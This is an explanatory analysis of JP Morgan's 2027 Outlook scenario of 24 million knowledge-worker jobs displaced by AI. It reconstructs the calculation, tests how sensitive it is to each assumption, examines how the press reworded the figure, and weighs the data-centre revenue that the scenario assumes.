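# The assumptions behind JP Morgan's scenario of 24 million knowledge-worker jobs displaced by AI

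## What JP Morgan published and what the figure means

In November 2026, the wealth-management business of JPMorgan Chase published a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) displaces about 24 million knowledge-worker jobs worldwide over five years. Knowledge workers are people who mainly handle information, such as analysts, programmers, accountants and administrators. A job is displaced if a person would have filled it but AI does the work instead. The bank's strategists calculated the figure from what businesses might spend on AI by the early 2030s, assuming how much of that money would replace workers and how much cheaper AI would be than a worker. They did not count jobs by firm or by occupation.

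### The Outlook and its argument about AI

The figure appears in the bank's Outlook for 2027, the latest edition of an annual publication in which its strategists tell clients where they expect markets to go and how to respond. On the Outlook's web page, J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The Price of Progress*, the bank attributes the work to its Global Investment Strategy Group, a team of economists, market strategists and asset-class specialists. Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy for the private bank and the wealth-management business, is the principal author of the annual Outlook, according to his biography in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Fixed income*.

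JP Morgan's strategists write for investors, who are often wealthy. In the inflation section, for instance, they compare US consumer prices, which rose about 3.5% a year from 2019 to 2025, with the luxury prices their clients pay, which rose more than 6%. The bank says in the small print that readers should not regard the material as a research report, and that other parts of the bank may hold different views.

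The Outlook has three themes: inflation, a world economy that is breaking up into rival blocs, and AI. The bank's editorial staff summarised them on 16 November on the website of Chase, the group's consumer bank, in J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026). On AI, the argument is that the boom has so far rewarded the companies that supply chips, equipment and power, and that the open question is now whether enough people and businesses will pay to use what those companies have built. To cover the costs of the data centres projected for the end of 2029, customers would need to spend roughly $2.9 trillion a year on AI in the early 2030s. This is the break-even revenue. Against it the strategists set an illustrative estimate of what businesses, consumers and governments might spend between them, about $3.6 trillion a year, and they caution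 that neither number is assured. (The Outlook's own page rounds the pair to $3 trillion and $3.5 trillion.)

Payrolls are one possible source of the trillions of dollars in projected AI revenue, because when a company buys AI services instead of paying a salary, the salary money becomes AI revenue. A video on the Outlook's page describes the business part of that spending as "inclusive of potential labor displacement" and puts the whole sum at about 9% of the wages of the world's knowledge workers. The 24 million figure is the number of jobs that a given amount of that spending would replace.

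Job displacement would help to pay for the data centres, but it might also threaten that revenue by turning people against using them. In the Chase summary, J.P. Morgan Wealth Management lists job disruption and public opposition among the things that could slow the adoption of AI. The summary does not contain the 24 million figure, and its overall view of AI is favourable. Phil Camporeale, the chief investment strategist, cites the firm's belief that US productivity could rise by 50% over the next 10 to 15 years.

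### The claim as reported

The general press picked up the figure on 27 November 2026, when the Indian news agency ANI distributed a story about the jobs passage. Webindia123 was among the outlets that ran it, under the title *AI may put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk globally* (2026). ANI reported that AI could displace around 24 million knowledge-worker jobs over the next five years "under an illustrative scenario", affecting about 1.3% of the global knowledge workforce a year. Spread evenly, that is 4.8 million jobs a year, and about 6.5% of the workforce by the end of the period.

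The 24 million figure depends on two stated conditions: half of potential business spending on AI goes towards replacing jobs people would otherwise have filled, and the AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces. In the news accounts, the 1.3% is a result of the scenario, as is the 24 million.

The word "potential" changes the meaning considerably, because the spending is itself an estimate for the early 2030s. Business Standard's *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* (2026), published the same morning, omits the word and gives the assumption as half of "enterprise spending on AI", which a reader could reasonably take to mean what companies spend today.

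The strategists qualified the figure in two ways. They wrote that much of the adjustment could come through "roles left unfilled rather than layoffs". They also thought disruption within jobs was more likely than the loss of whole jobs, because a job is a collection of tasks and AI can so far take on or assist with only some of them. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 24 million as the bank's central expectation, and ANI's account gives no probability for it.

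### What the terms cover

Three imaginary firms illustrate what the number counts. An insurer does not replace a claims analyst who retires, because an AI system now processes the claims. A software company lays off a programmer and gives the work to an AI coding agent. An accountancy practice keeps all its accountants, but AI now drafts the monthly reconciliations, and the accountants check the drafts and spend the hours they save advising clients.

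The insurer and the software company have each displaced one job, but only the programmer was dismissed, so a count of layoffs would miss the insurer's case. The accountancy practice has displaced nobody and is an example of what the bank means by disruption within jobs. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish. If the accountants get through so much more work that the practice skips the trainee it would have hired next autumn, the change in tasks has become displacement, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether AI or weak demand was the reason. Displacement is hard to observe directly because it is always a comparison with hiring that did not happen.

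The bank's own reading of the US labour market a few months earlier fits the insurer and the accountants better than the software company. *Is AI taking jobs?* (2026), an August article by J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's editorial staff, found no sign of mass unemployment from AI in the broad data. To the staff, the most visible effects looked like slower hiring and redesigned roles, especially in desk jobs with a lot of routine communication.

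ANI's text switches from jobs to people in its US figure, describing 16 million displaced roles as "16 million workers affected". But no one on the payroll holds an unfilled post, so the person affected is an applicant, perhaps a recent graduate, who was not offered the job.

Exposure is a much broader idea than displacement. It means the share of tasks or jobs that AI could in principle affect, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The jobs at all three firms are exposed, and so are those at a fourth accountancy or insurance firm that has never bought an AI tool. In rich countries, AI could affect more than 60% of jobs, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate that J.P. Morgan Private Bank cites in *Jobs in the AI revolution*. According to ANI's account of the Outlook, about two-thirds of American tasks are exposed, but people so far use AI in only 6% of work hours. Comparing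 60% with 1.3% a year doesn't show that the bank is being cautious, because the first figure measures jobs AI could affect and the second measures jobs lost.

The 24 million is a gross figure, meaning it counts the jobs that AI spending replaces. A net figure would subtract the jobs created over the same period. If the insurer hires an engineer to run its claims system, the gross loss across the three firms is still two jobs, but the net loss is one. The reported conditions include no deduction for jobs that new products, lower prices or the AI industry itself might create.

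In an August 2025 note reported by Fortune (2025), Manoukian argued that new functions had more than made up for the jobs that the steam engine, electricity and the computer each made obsolete. He thought AI could follow the same path of "violent task churn, then broad productivity growth". The note is compatible with the scenario, because an economy could displace 24 million jobs in five years and still end with more people in work if it created more than 24 million others in that time. But the long-run record of steam and electricity is weak evidence about whether it would do so in any particular five years.

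Definitions of "knowledge worker" vary. Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at the bank, used a narrower category in a note that Fortune (2025) covered in August 2025: "non-routine cognitive occupations", meaning jobs made up mostly of mental work that does not follow a fixed procedure. A programmer fits both the broad and the narrow definition. A clerk who copies figures from forms into a database is a knowledge worker in the broad sense, because the job is handling information, but falls outside Tasci's category because the work is routine. *Jobs in the AI revolution*, from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, gave the number of knowledge workers in the United States as 71 million, with average pay of $85,000. The figure appeared in a passage about how venture capitalists size the market for AI, a purpose that rather favours a broad definition.

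The last distinction is between a forecast, which is what its author expects to happen, and a scenario, which is what would follow if certain assumptions held. If the head of the accountancy practice says she will hire two fewer trainees next year, she has made a forecast, and next year will show whether she was right. If she says she would need two fewer trainees should the software halve the time spent on reconciliations and clients buy no extra advice, she has described a scenario, and a year in which clients do buy extra advice doesn't prove it wrong. Criticising a scenario means checking its arithmetic or asking whether its assumptions are believable.

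In a note to the AI revenue estimates on the Outlook's page, J.P. Morgan Private Bank calls them illustrative, dependent on their assumptions and "not a forecast". The jobs figure takes its spending from those estimates, so it cannot be more certain than they are.

### How the press worded it

Several outlets ran ANI's text nearly unchanged and differed mainly in their headlines. The webindia123 headline used the phrase "may put at risk". Deccan Chronicle's *AI May Threaten 24 Million Global Jobs In Five Years* (2026) made a slightly broader claim by omitting the restriction to knowledge workers. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* kept the restriction, and its editors added in the summary that AI was more likely to transform roles than to eliminate them.

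Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* is among the more careful accounts. It states both assumptions, and its headline adds that many of the jobs "May Simply Go Unfilled". But the title in the page's code, which browser tabs and search engines typically show, is "AI Threatens 24 Million Jobs Globally Over Five Years", with no "could" or "may". The strongest wording appeared a day later in the Telugu-language daily Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐతో ఐదేళ్లలో 2.4 కోట్ల ఉద్యోగాలకు ఎసరు!* (2026), whose English page title is "AI May Eliminate 24 Million Jobs Worldwide in Five Years Warns JPMorgan".

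Even milder wording distorts the claim. "AI could displace 24 million jobs" sounds like a statement about likelihood or an upper limit. The strategists claimed that AI *would* displace about that many *if* spending, replacement and cost matched their assumptions, which leaves open how likely that is. "At risk" usually describes a larger pool of jobs, only some of which will disappear, but in the scenario all 24 million do. A headline with "at risk" therefore makes the scenario sound both milder and more like a prediction.

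By 1 December, bdnews24.com had published a version of the story that came through the Indian broadcaster NDTV, titled *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026). It gives the figure as "up to" 24 million, a ceiling that is not in ANI's text. The word "disruption" is also unfortunate, because the bank had used that idea for the outcome it thought more likely, in which people keep their jobs but do different things in them. ANI and Open Magazine both report that 16 million of the jobs would be in the United States if two-thirds of the displacement happened there, but bdnews24.com gives the 16 million as an estimate without that condition.

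The verb "warns" is also misleading because people at the bank hold different views on this subject. In his 2025 note, Tasci wrote that the next recession might bring "large-scale displacement" in the occupations he was describing. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, has been much calmer. *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July he told people to stop being "breathless" about AI job loss, arguing that technology has historically created new jobs.

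The bdnews24 article is loosely worded, but it gives the dollar amounts missing from ANI's text. Annual business spending on AI would have to reach about $2.4 trillion by the early 2030s, with about $1.2 trillion of it replacing labour. The article omits the assumption that AI costs half as much as a worker, which ANI includes, so a reader needs both accounts to redo the calculation.

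## How the calculation reaches 24 million jobs

The press accounts contain enough of the bank's assumptions to rebuild most of the calculation. It starts with what businesses might spend on AI in a year, takes the part that replaces workers, and divides it by what the AI costs per job.

### From spending to jobs

In the scenario, businesses spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s. This is apparently their share of the roughly $3.6 trillion that the strategists think all customers might spend. Half of the business spending, $1.2 trillion, pays for work that companies would otherwise have employed people to do. The other half makes existing staff more productive and is not counted toward the 24 million displaced jobs.

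In the scenario, AI costs about half as much as the employees it replaces, so $1.2 trillion of AI does work that would have cost employers $2.4 trillion a year. Divided among 24 million employees, that is $100,000 a year each, and the AI that does one person's job costs $50,000.

As a formula:

**jobs displaced = (replacement share × business spending on AI) ÷ (cost ratio × yearly cost of a worker)**

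The replacement share is the part of the spending that pays for work people would otherwise do, and the cost ratio is the cost of AI doing a job divided by the cost of employing a person to do it. With the scenario's numbers:

(0.5 × $2.4 trillion) ÷ (0.5 × $100,000) = $1.2 trillion ÷ $50,000 = 24 million

Suppose an insurer would have paid $100,000 a year to employ a claims analyst, but an AI system does the job for $50,000. The insurer also spends $50,000 a year on AI tools for the staff it keeps, so it spends $100,000 on AI in total and has one fewer job. The scenario multiplies this example by 24 million, with one job displaced for every $100,000 a year that businesses spend on AI.

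In this calculation, $2.4 trillion is both the total AI bill and what the displaced workers would have cost. The two amounts are equal only because the replacement share and the cost ratio are both one half and cancel out. If the replacement share were 40%, businesses would still spend $2.4 trillion on AI, but the displaced workers would have cost $1.92 trillion.

The coincidence also means that businesses as a group would save on staff exactly what they spend on AI, so they would get the productivity tools at no net cost.

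### Which numbers the bank states

A Gujarati-language report of 30 November by Akila News (2026) gives the two dollar amounts and the cost ratio in one place. Otherwise, readers have to combine bdnews24.com with the ANI story on webindia123 to get all three figures. None of the three reports gives the cost of a worker or the size of the knowledge workforce, so both have to be worked out backwards.

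| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on AI, early 2030s | about $2.4 trillion a year | stated |
| Replacement share | one half | stated |
| Spending that replaces labour | about $1.2 trillion a year | stated |
| Cost ratio | about one half | stated |
| Jobs displaced over five years | about 24 million | stated, as a result |
| Displacement rate | about 1.3% a year | stated, as a result |
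| Cost of AI per displaced job | about $50,000 a year | inferred |
| Cost of employing a worker | about $100,000 a year | inferred |
| Size of the knowledge workforce | about 370 million | inferred |

In the notes at the foot of the Outlook's web page, J.P. Morgan Private Bank explains how it calculates break-even revenue for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity. This is the yearly revenue needed to cover the pre-tax cost of capital, recover the money spent on each asset over its useful life (five years for AI chips) and pay the running costs. The bank's sources include its own research, the research group Epoch AI and the market researcher Gartner, and it refers readers to an appendix for the full methodology. The notes on the page include no pay figure, headcount or cost ratio.

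The $100,000 is therefore the value that makes the reported inputs produce the reported result, but the reconstruction can't prove that the strategists used it. If they had assumed a cost of $80,000 per worker, they would have got 30 million jobs. If they had then cut that total by a fifth for some unreported reason, they would have reached 24 million, and working backwards would still give $100,000.

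The $100,000 is also a cost to the employer, which is usually more than the salary because it includes payroll taxes, pension contributions and other benefits. If these added 25% to pay, a worker who cost $100,000 would earn a salary of $80,000. The accounts describe the figure only as what workers "cost", and the strategists may have used wages alone. For comparison, J.P. Morgan Private Bank has quoted an average salary of $85,000 for knowledge workers in the United States.

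### Where the 1.3% comes from

Spread evenly over five years, 24 million displaced jobs comes to 4.8 million a year. If that is 1.3% of the knowledge workforce, the workforce is about 370 million people (4.8 million ÷ 0.013), though this figure depends heavily on who qualifies as a knowledge worker.

The formula produces the 24 million without using the 1.3%. The percentage comes from dividing the 24 million by five and then by a headcount. Open Magazine follows this order, giving the replacement share and the cost ratio as conditions and the 1.3% as what the impact would be "under those conditions".

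The arithmetic alone can't show whether the scenario starts from AI spending or from the rate of job displacement, because the calculation works in both directions. Someone who assumed that AI displaces 1.3% of 370 million workers each year would get 24 million jobs after five years, and from that $1.2 trillion of AI spending. But in all the press accounts that set out the reasoning, the spending is a condition and the percentage follows from it. A critic who thinks 1.3% a year is too high therefore has to say which of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

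The wage comparison in the Outlook's video helps to check the inferred pay and headcount. If $3.5 trillion is about 9% of the wages of the world's knowledge workers, those wages total about $39 trillion. Divided among 370 million people, that is about $105,000 each. Since the bank rounded both percentages, the true average could be from about $96,000 to $116,000.

The $100,000 from the jobs calculation falls inside that range. This is decent evidence that the strategists used a figure close to it, and that the jobs figure and the wage comparison rest on the same idea of who counts as a knowledge worker. It is not evidence that the idea is right, because the numbers could agree just as well if the headcount and the wage were both wrong.

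### Why 24 million is a level

In the scenario, businesses spend $1.2 trillion per year, while the 24 million displaced jobs are a total for five years. Multiplying 24 million by five to get 120 million would therefore be a mistake.

Spending $1.2 trillion on AI every year keeps the number of displaced jobs at 24 million rather than adding another 24 million each year, because AI that does a job has to be paid for every year, just as the employee would have been. When the insurer pays $50,000 in the first year, the analyst's job disappears. In the second year it pays another $50,000 to keep the system processing claims, and no second job disappears. In the same way, $1.2 trillion buys one year's work of 24 million people.

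The 24 million is what economists call a level or stock, in this case the number of jobs missing from the economy at the end of the five years. Reaching that level takes an average flow of 4.8 million jobs lost per year. ANI's account similarly divides the American figure of 16 million jobs by five years to get roughly 3 million a year.

If spending grew at an even pace, businesses would spend $240 billion on replacing labour in the first year, enough to replace the work of 4.8 million people. In the second year they would spend $480 billion, half to keep those jobs displaced and half to displace another 4.8 million. By the fifth year they would spend the full $1.2 trillion.

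If businesses then kept their total AI spending at $2.4 trillion, displacement would stop. To displace another 4.8 million jobs in a sixth year, with the other assumptions unchanged, they would have to raise that spending to almost $2.9 trillion. If they cut it, they would presumably have to hire people again or leave the work undone.

The even pace is a simplifying assumption, and the strategists expect companies to adopt AI unevenly. Suppose the spending doubled every year and reached $1.2 trillion in the fifth. AI would have displaced 12 million jobs by the end of year four and 24 million by the end of year five, so half the displacement would happen in the final year. The annual displacement rate would rise from about 0.4% in the first year to over 3% in the fifth, but would still average 1.3%. Someone who saw almost no effect on the labour market in the first two years could easily conclude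 that the scenario had failed.

The formula counts all the AI spending that replaces labour in the early 2030s, including any that already does so today. If companies now spend $100 billion a year on AI that does people's jobs, then at $50,000 a job they have already displaced 2 million of the 24 million jobs, and 22 million are still to come. The accounts describe all 24 million as being displaced over the next five years, which is strictly true only if AI has not replaced anyone yet.

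### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table below changes one of the formula's four inputs and leaves the others as in the scenario, to show how that input affects the result. The percentages assume a workforce of 370 million.

| Input changed | Jobs displaced over five years | Displacement rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 million | 1.3% |
| Replacement share of 25% | 12 million | 0.65% |
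| Business spending of $1.2 trillion a year | 12 million | 0.65% |
| Cost ratio of 75% | 16 million | 0.9% |
| Cost ratio of 25% | 48 million | 2.6% |
| Yearly cost of a worker of $50,000 | 48 million | 2.6% |

Halving the spending or the replacement share halves the number of jobs. Halving the cost ratio or the cost of a worker doubles it.

Because the calculation multiplies and divides its inputs, errors in them compound. With a replacement share of 25% and a cost ratio of 75%, the result is 8 million. With a cost ratio of 25% and workers who cost $50,000, it is 96 million, about a quarter of the workforce. The scenario uses one half for the replacement share and "about half" for the cost ratio. A replacement share of 45% and a cost ratio of 55% would give just under 20 million, while swapping those values would give about 29 million. Writing "24 million" rather than "20 to 30 million"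 therefore implies more precision than the inputs support.

In the cost-ratio rows, cheaper AI displaces more jobs because the table holds spending fixed. If the price of AI per job falls from $50,000 to $25,000 and companies still spend $1.2 trillion on replacing workers, they replace twice as many.

But a company that wants to replace ten analysts might pay half as much for the AI and keep the difference, so the number of jobs displaced would stay the same and spending would fall. The result would most likely be somewhere in between, because a lower price would persuade some companies to automate more jobs. Holding spending fixed made sense for the strategists, who were asking whether AI could earn enough to pay for the data centres, but it is an odd choice for anyone mainly interested in jobs.

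A cost ratio of 100% gives 12 million jobs. Few companies would pay more for AI than for the person it replaces, unless it did the work better or faster. So 12 million is close to a minimum, assuming $1.2 trillion of replacement spending and $100,000 per worker.

The last row of the table doubles the result because it lowers the price of AI. The formula's denominator is the cost ratio multiplied by the cost of a worker, which gives the price of the AI that does one job. If a worker costs $50,000 and the ratio stays at one half, that price falls to $25,000. If the AI still cost $50,000, the formula would again give 24 million, but companies would save nothing by switching and probably wouldn't bother.

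The scenario uses a worldwide average for pay and a single cost ratio, which hides differences between countries. An AI service may cost much the same in Manila as in New York, but a clerk in Manila earns less. The estimate of 24 million jobs could therefore be too high or too low, depending on where companies spend on AI.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for new jobs, so its result is a gross figure. The bank was more explicit about offsetting factors when it discussed a similar number in an article on the labour market. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. J.P. Morgan Private Bank translated this into 10 million to 25 million net job losses, assuming "no countervailing force", such as job gains in new industries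 or government intervention.

The calculation leaves out jobs that would be created when the money in the scenario is spent again. Companies save $2.4 trillion a year in labor costs and pay $1.2 trillion for the AI, so they are $1.2 trillion a year better off. They might use this to lower prices, pay shareholders or invest, and in each case somebody eventually spends at least part of it on things that other people make. The $1.2 trillion that goes to AI suppliers also pays for chips, electricity and construction, which require workers too.

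Some of the formula's omissions could make the 24 million figure too low rather than too high. Displaced workers who don't find another job have less to spend, so shops and restaurants near them may cut staff, and the formula doesn't count those losses.

Separately, AI can increase demand within the same business. If AI makes it cheaper to process claims, an insurer can lower its premiums and sell more policies, and may then need more people for the work AI can't do. The consultancy BCG expects companies to need more workers, and sometimes new kinds of roles, where productivity gains raise demand for the final product and AI has a lot of potential to help people in their jobs.

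Figures from Manoukian, the Outlook's principal author, show how much demand can matter. In the note that Fortune reported, he estimated that American companies needed eight employees for every $1 million of revenue in the 1980s and six by the 2000s. If the revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices would account for some of that drop. At constant sales, the drop would have meant a quarter fewer jobs, but a company whose sales grew by a third would have employed as many people at the end of the period as at the start. The formula accounts for a fall in employees per dollar of revenue but not for growth in sales.

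The formula also holds wages fixed. If AI took over much of the work in an occupation, the remaining workers would compete for fewer posts, and their pay might fall. This would make them cheaper relative to AI, and some companies would then keep staff they had planned to replace, so the formula might overstate the number of jobs lost. The workers would still be worse off. Manoukian cites hand-loom weavers as a group that lost out to new technology. Their real wages halved between 1806 and 1820, after the steam engine arrived. A count of displaced jobs would not include weavers who kept working for half the pay.

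## The assumed $2.4 trillion a year of business spending on AI

The scenario starts from data centres rather than the labour market. JP Morgan's strategists arrived at the $2.4 trillion figure while examining whether customers could ever pay for the computing capacity that technology companies are building.

### From data centres to business spending

The strategists derive the break-even revenue of about $2.9 trillion a year from the data-centre capacity they expect the world to have at the end of 2029 and the revenue each gigawatt (GW) has to earn. Businesses apparently account for two-thirds of the roughly $3.6 trillion that customers might spend, which leaves $1.2 trillion for consumers and governments, or about $150 a year for every person on Earth.

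The $2.9 trillion is a cost, so it doesn't show that customers will spend that much. The estimate of 24 million jobs uses the larger total for potential spending. If customers spent only enough to cover the cost, and businesses still paid two-thirds, business spending would be about $1.9 trillion and the formula would give 19 million jobs.

On the Outlook's page, J.P. Morgan Private Bank rounds the totals to $3 trillion and $3.5 trillion and calls the gap between them "a reasonable yet uncertain cushion". The cushion is 24% of the break-even revenue with the exact figures and 17% with the rounded ones. Either way, it would disappear if customers spent a fifth less than the bank thinks they might.

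The bank puts the $3.5 trillion at about 20% of the revenues of the companies in the S&P 500 share index, a little more than half of what the world now spends on information technology, and more than the revenue of either the car or the oil industry. The $2.4 trillion from businesses would alone be over a third of today's technology spending, and companies could hardly find that much in their existing software budgets. But it is only about 6% of the roughly $39 trillion that the world's knowledge workers earn on the bank's figures, which helps to explain why the strategists looked at payrolls.

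### What a gigawatt has to earn

Break-even revenue works rather like a mortgage payment, over five years in the case of the chips, with running costs on top. Public estimates are enough to work through an example. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion: roughly $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply. The research group Epoch AI turns such sums into yearly costs with a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the purchase price that the owner has to earn back each year:

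**factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years. A cost of capital of 6.5% and a life of five years give 0.24, which is the factor Epoch AI uses for computing equipment. Its factor for buildings, which last longer, is 0.13. For the $41 billion campus:

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion × 0.24 | $6.7 billion |
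| Buildings and power supply | $13 billion × 0.13 | $1.7 billion |
| Electricity | 71% average use, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | $8.9 billion |

Staff, maintenance and taxes would add somewhat more. Epoch AI's own model, which uses an earlier generation of Nvidia chips and counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, gives a total of $8.5 billion a year, including all running costs. That estimate rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

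Estimates of the purchase price also vary. In October 2026, the brokerage Bernstein put it at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per GW, depending on the chips, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). A year earlier, Bernstein's figure was $35 billion and Nvidia's was $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). With the factors above and the same mix of equipment and buildings, these estimates imply yearly capital costs of about $7 billion to $12 billion per GW.

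At $9 billion per GW, $2.9 trillion would pay for more than 320 GW of data centres. That looks far too high for 2029. JP Morgan's credit strategists expect the AI industry to build 151 GW between 2027 and 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion, according to CFi.CN's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026). The Outlook therefore probably uses a much higher figure per gigawatt. A higher cost of capital explains little of the difference, because at 12% the yearly cost of the computing equipment rises only from $6.7 billion to $7.8 billion.

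A more likely explanation is that customers' money has to cover the AI developers' research, staff and marketing, and a profit for each company along the way, as well as the building and its chips. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that in an October version of Van Nieuwerburgh's model, the 188 GW that American companies add by 2032 would need revenue of $3.55 trillion a year, or about $19 billion per GW. The model assumes that operating costs take half of the revenue, which leaves $9.4 billion per GW for the investors, close to the $8.4 billion of capital costs in the example above. At $19 billion per GW, the bank's $2.9 trillion would pay for about 150 GW.

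### How firm the hurdle is

Estimates of the revenue that AI needs range from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to several trillion, partly because they cover different amounts of building. J.P. Morgan estimated in an earlier report, summarised in AllMind's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, that a 10% return on the investment then projected through 2030 would require $650 billion a year. The consultancy Bain estimates that the industry will need $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026).

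| Estimate | What it covers | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan, earlier report | Investment projected through 2030 | $650 billion |
| J.P. Morgan, 2027 Outlook | World capacity projected for the end of 2029 | $2.9 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | US capacity added by 2032 | $3.55 trillion |
| Bain, September 2026 | The AI industry by 2031 | $6 trillion |

EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh's figure rises to $5.38 trillion if only a third of revenue is left after operating costs, and to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts three years instead of six. Goldman Sachs, which expects about $7.6 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2026 and 2031, also lists the useful life of chips among the assumptions that could materially change its total.

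The estimates in the table are compatible, but they make the bank's cushion look temporary. The bank's $3.6 trillion of potential global spending would barely pay for the American capacity in Van Nieuwerburgh's model and would meet only 60% of Bain's requirement. Customers would have to keep increasing their spending after the early 2030s, or construction would have to slow.

JP Morgan's credit strategists forecast that capital spending on AI will reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and that its quarterly growth will drop sharply, perhaps to zero, by early 2028, according to Eastmoney's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声* (2026). But even if spending levels off at over a trillion dollars a year, the part that doesn't go to replacing worn-out chips will still add capacity, so the hurdle would probably keep rising.

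Forecasts of this spending have also gone out of date quickly. In June, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, to spend $650 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By November, Stephen Parker, a co-head of the bank's investment strategy group, was estimating AI capital spending for the year at about $800 billion, 50% more than people had expected in January.

### How fast business spending would have to grow

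Current AI revenue is a small fraction of the assumed $2.4 trillion a year. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that the hyperscalers spend $12 on new capacity for every dollar they earn from AI, and puts their capital spending for 2026 at $575 billion. These estimates imply that they earn about $48 billion a year from AI.

This is only a rough guide to what businesses spend. It leaves out what customers pay directly to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may include cloud-computing bills that those developers pay with investors' money rather than customer revenue. The table below therefore starts from several possible levels of business spending in 2026. It gives the yearly growth needed to reach $2.4 trillion by 2031 and by 2033, since "early 2030s" is a loose date.

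| Business spending on AI in 2026 | Yearly growth needed to reach $2.4 trillion by 2031 | By 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 117% | 74% |
| $100 billion | 89% | 57% |
| $200 billion | 64% | 43% |
| $400 billion | 43% | 29% |

Even the companies building the data centres, which set their own investment, have not sustained the faster of these rates for long. By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose about 33% a year, from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to double in 2026 to over $800 billion, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. BloombergNEF analyst Arnold (2026) puts the 2026 rise for a wider group of 14 operators at about two-thirds, from just under $450 billion to nearly $750 billion.

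Rapid growth also becomes harder to sustain as the amounts get bigger. If businesses spend $200 billion on AI in 2026 and raise that by 64% a year, they would have to add about $130 billion in 2027 and $940 billion in 2031. The 2031 increase alone would exceed the hyperscalers' entire capital spending in 2026. If AI prices keep falling, the amount of work that businesses give to AI would have to grow even faster than their spending.

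Business spending on AI could still reach $2.4 trillion a year. Few products have had a potential market as large as the world's desk work, and a company with a working AI system can quickly extend it to more tasks. But reaching $2.4 trillion would require several years of growth at rates usually seen in small markets, and a delay of a few years would greatly affect both the data centres' owners and the jobs figure.

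### Who expects the revenue and who doubts it

JP Morgan's strategists write on the Outlook's page that AI will ultimately deliver, but concede that investors would have to believe it will be as ubiquitous as cars or oil by the 2030s. In a webcast on the same page, Sitara Sundar, the head of alternative investment strategy, said that S&P 500 companies that talk about using AI were reporting stronger growth in margins and earnings than those that don't, even outside the technology sector. This is weak evidence that AI pays for itself, because profitable companies have more money to spend on AI and executives may be keener to talk about it when results are good.

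Sundar also named a lack of revenue as one of the main risks to the Outlook. She said much of the current adoption is in "a handful of players" and has to broaden.

Other banks' reports are also fairly reassuring. Dubach, in *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI*, finds that all those that discuss a possible bubble conclude that the AI boom differs from the late-1990s boom in internet shares. Their main evidence is that Nvidia trades at 25 to 30 times its expected earnings, while Cisco, which sold the internet's networking equipment, traded at about 140 times in March 2000. But Nvidia's earnings come largely from the construction of data centres, so a moderate share price relative to those earnings doesn't show that anybody will pay enough to use the finished data centres.

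Bain is more doubtful. It thinks productivity gains at businesses will not cover the $6 trillion, and that companies may have to invent lines of business that barely exist today, according to *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026). If much of the revenue came from new products, or from the robots in factories and vehicles that JP Morgan mentions as a possible extra source, the data centres could pay for themselves while displacing fewer knowledge workers than the scenario assumes.

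Computing capacity is scarce at the moment, so its owners can charge a lot for it. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that today's prices are a poor guide to what owners will be able to charge once the capacity now under construction opens.

SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) has the slowest timetable. It forecasts nearly $4 trillion of cumulative capital spending and just under $2 trillion of cumulative AI revenue by 2030, with yearly revenue overtaking yearly spending in about 2032 and large gains after that. On that forecast, customers could not be spending anything like $3.6 trillion a year by 2030. However, the forecast dates from November 2025, and capital spending has already run well ahead of it, with JP Morgan's figures for 2026 and 2027 alone adding up to $2.2 trillion.

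Continued data-centre construction is poor evidence that the revenue will arrive. *AI-conscious asset allocation*, a paper from J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, points out that rich and profitable companies are subsidising the boom. Their money protects it from the defaults that ended earlier booms, but could also keep overinvestment going "long past the point of adequate returns". The data centres could all open on schedule and business spending on AI could still fall far short of $2.4 trillion a year.

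### Displacement on both sides of the calculation

In the Outlook's video, the bank describes business spending as "inclusive of potential labor displacement". If so, the estimate already includes money that companies would otherwise have paid to people. But in press accounts such as Open Magazine's, the displaced jobs follow from the spending. The bank therefore seems to include displacement in its estimate and also infer displacement from it.

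Whether this makes the argument circular depends on how the strategists arrived at $2.4 trillion. They may have estimated total business spending, perhaps from technology budgets and adoption rates, and then assumed that half of it would replace workers. In that case, the 24 million figure is that half converted from dollars into jobs, and it is as reliable as the spending estimate.

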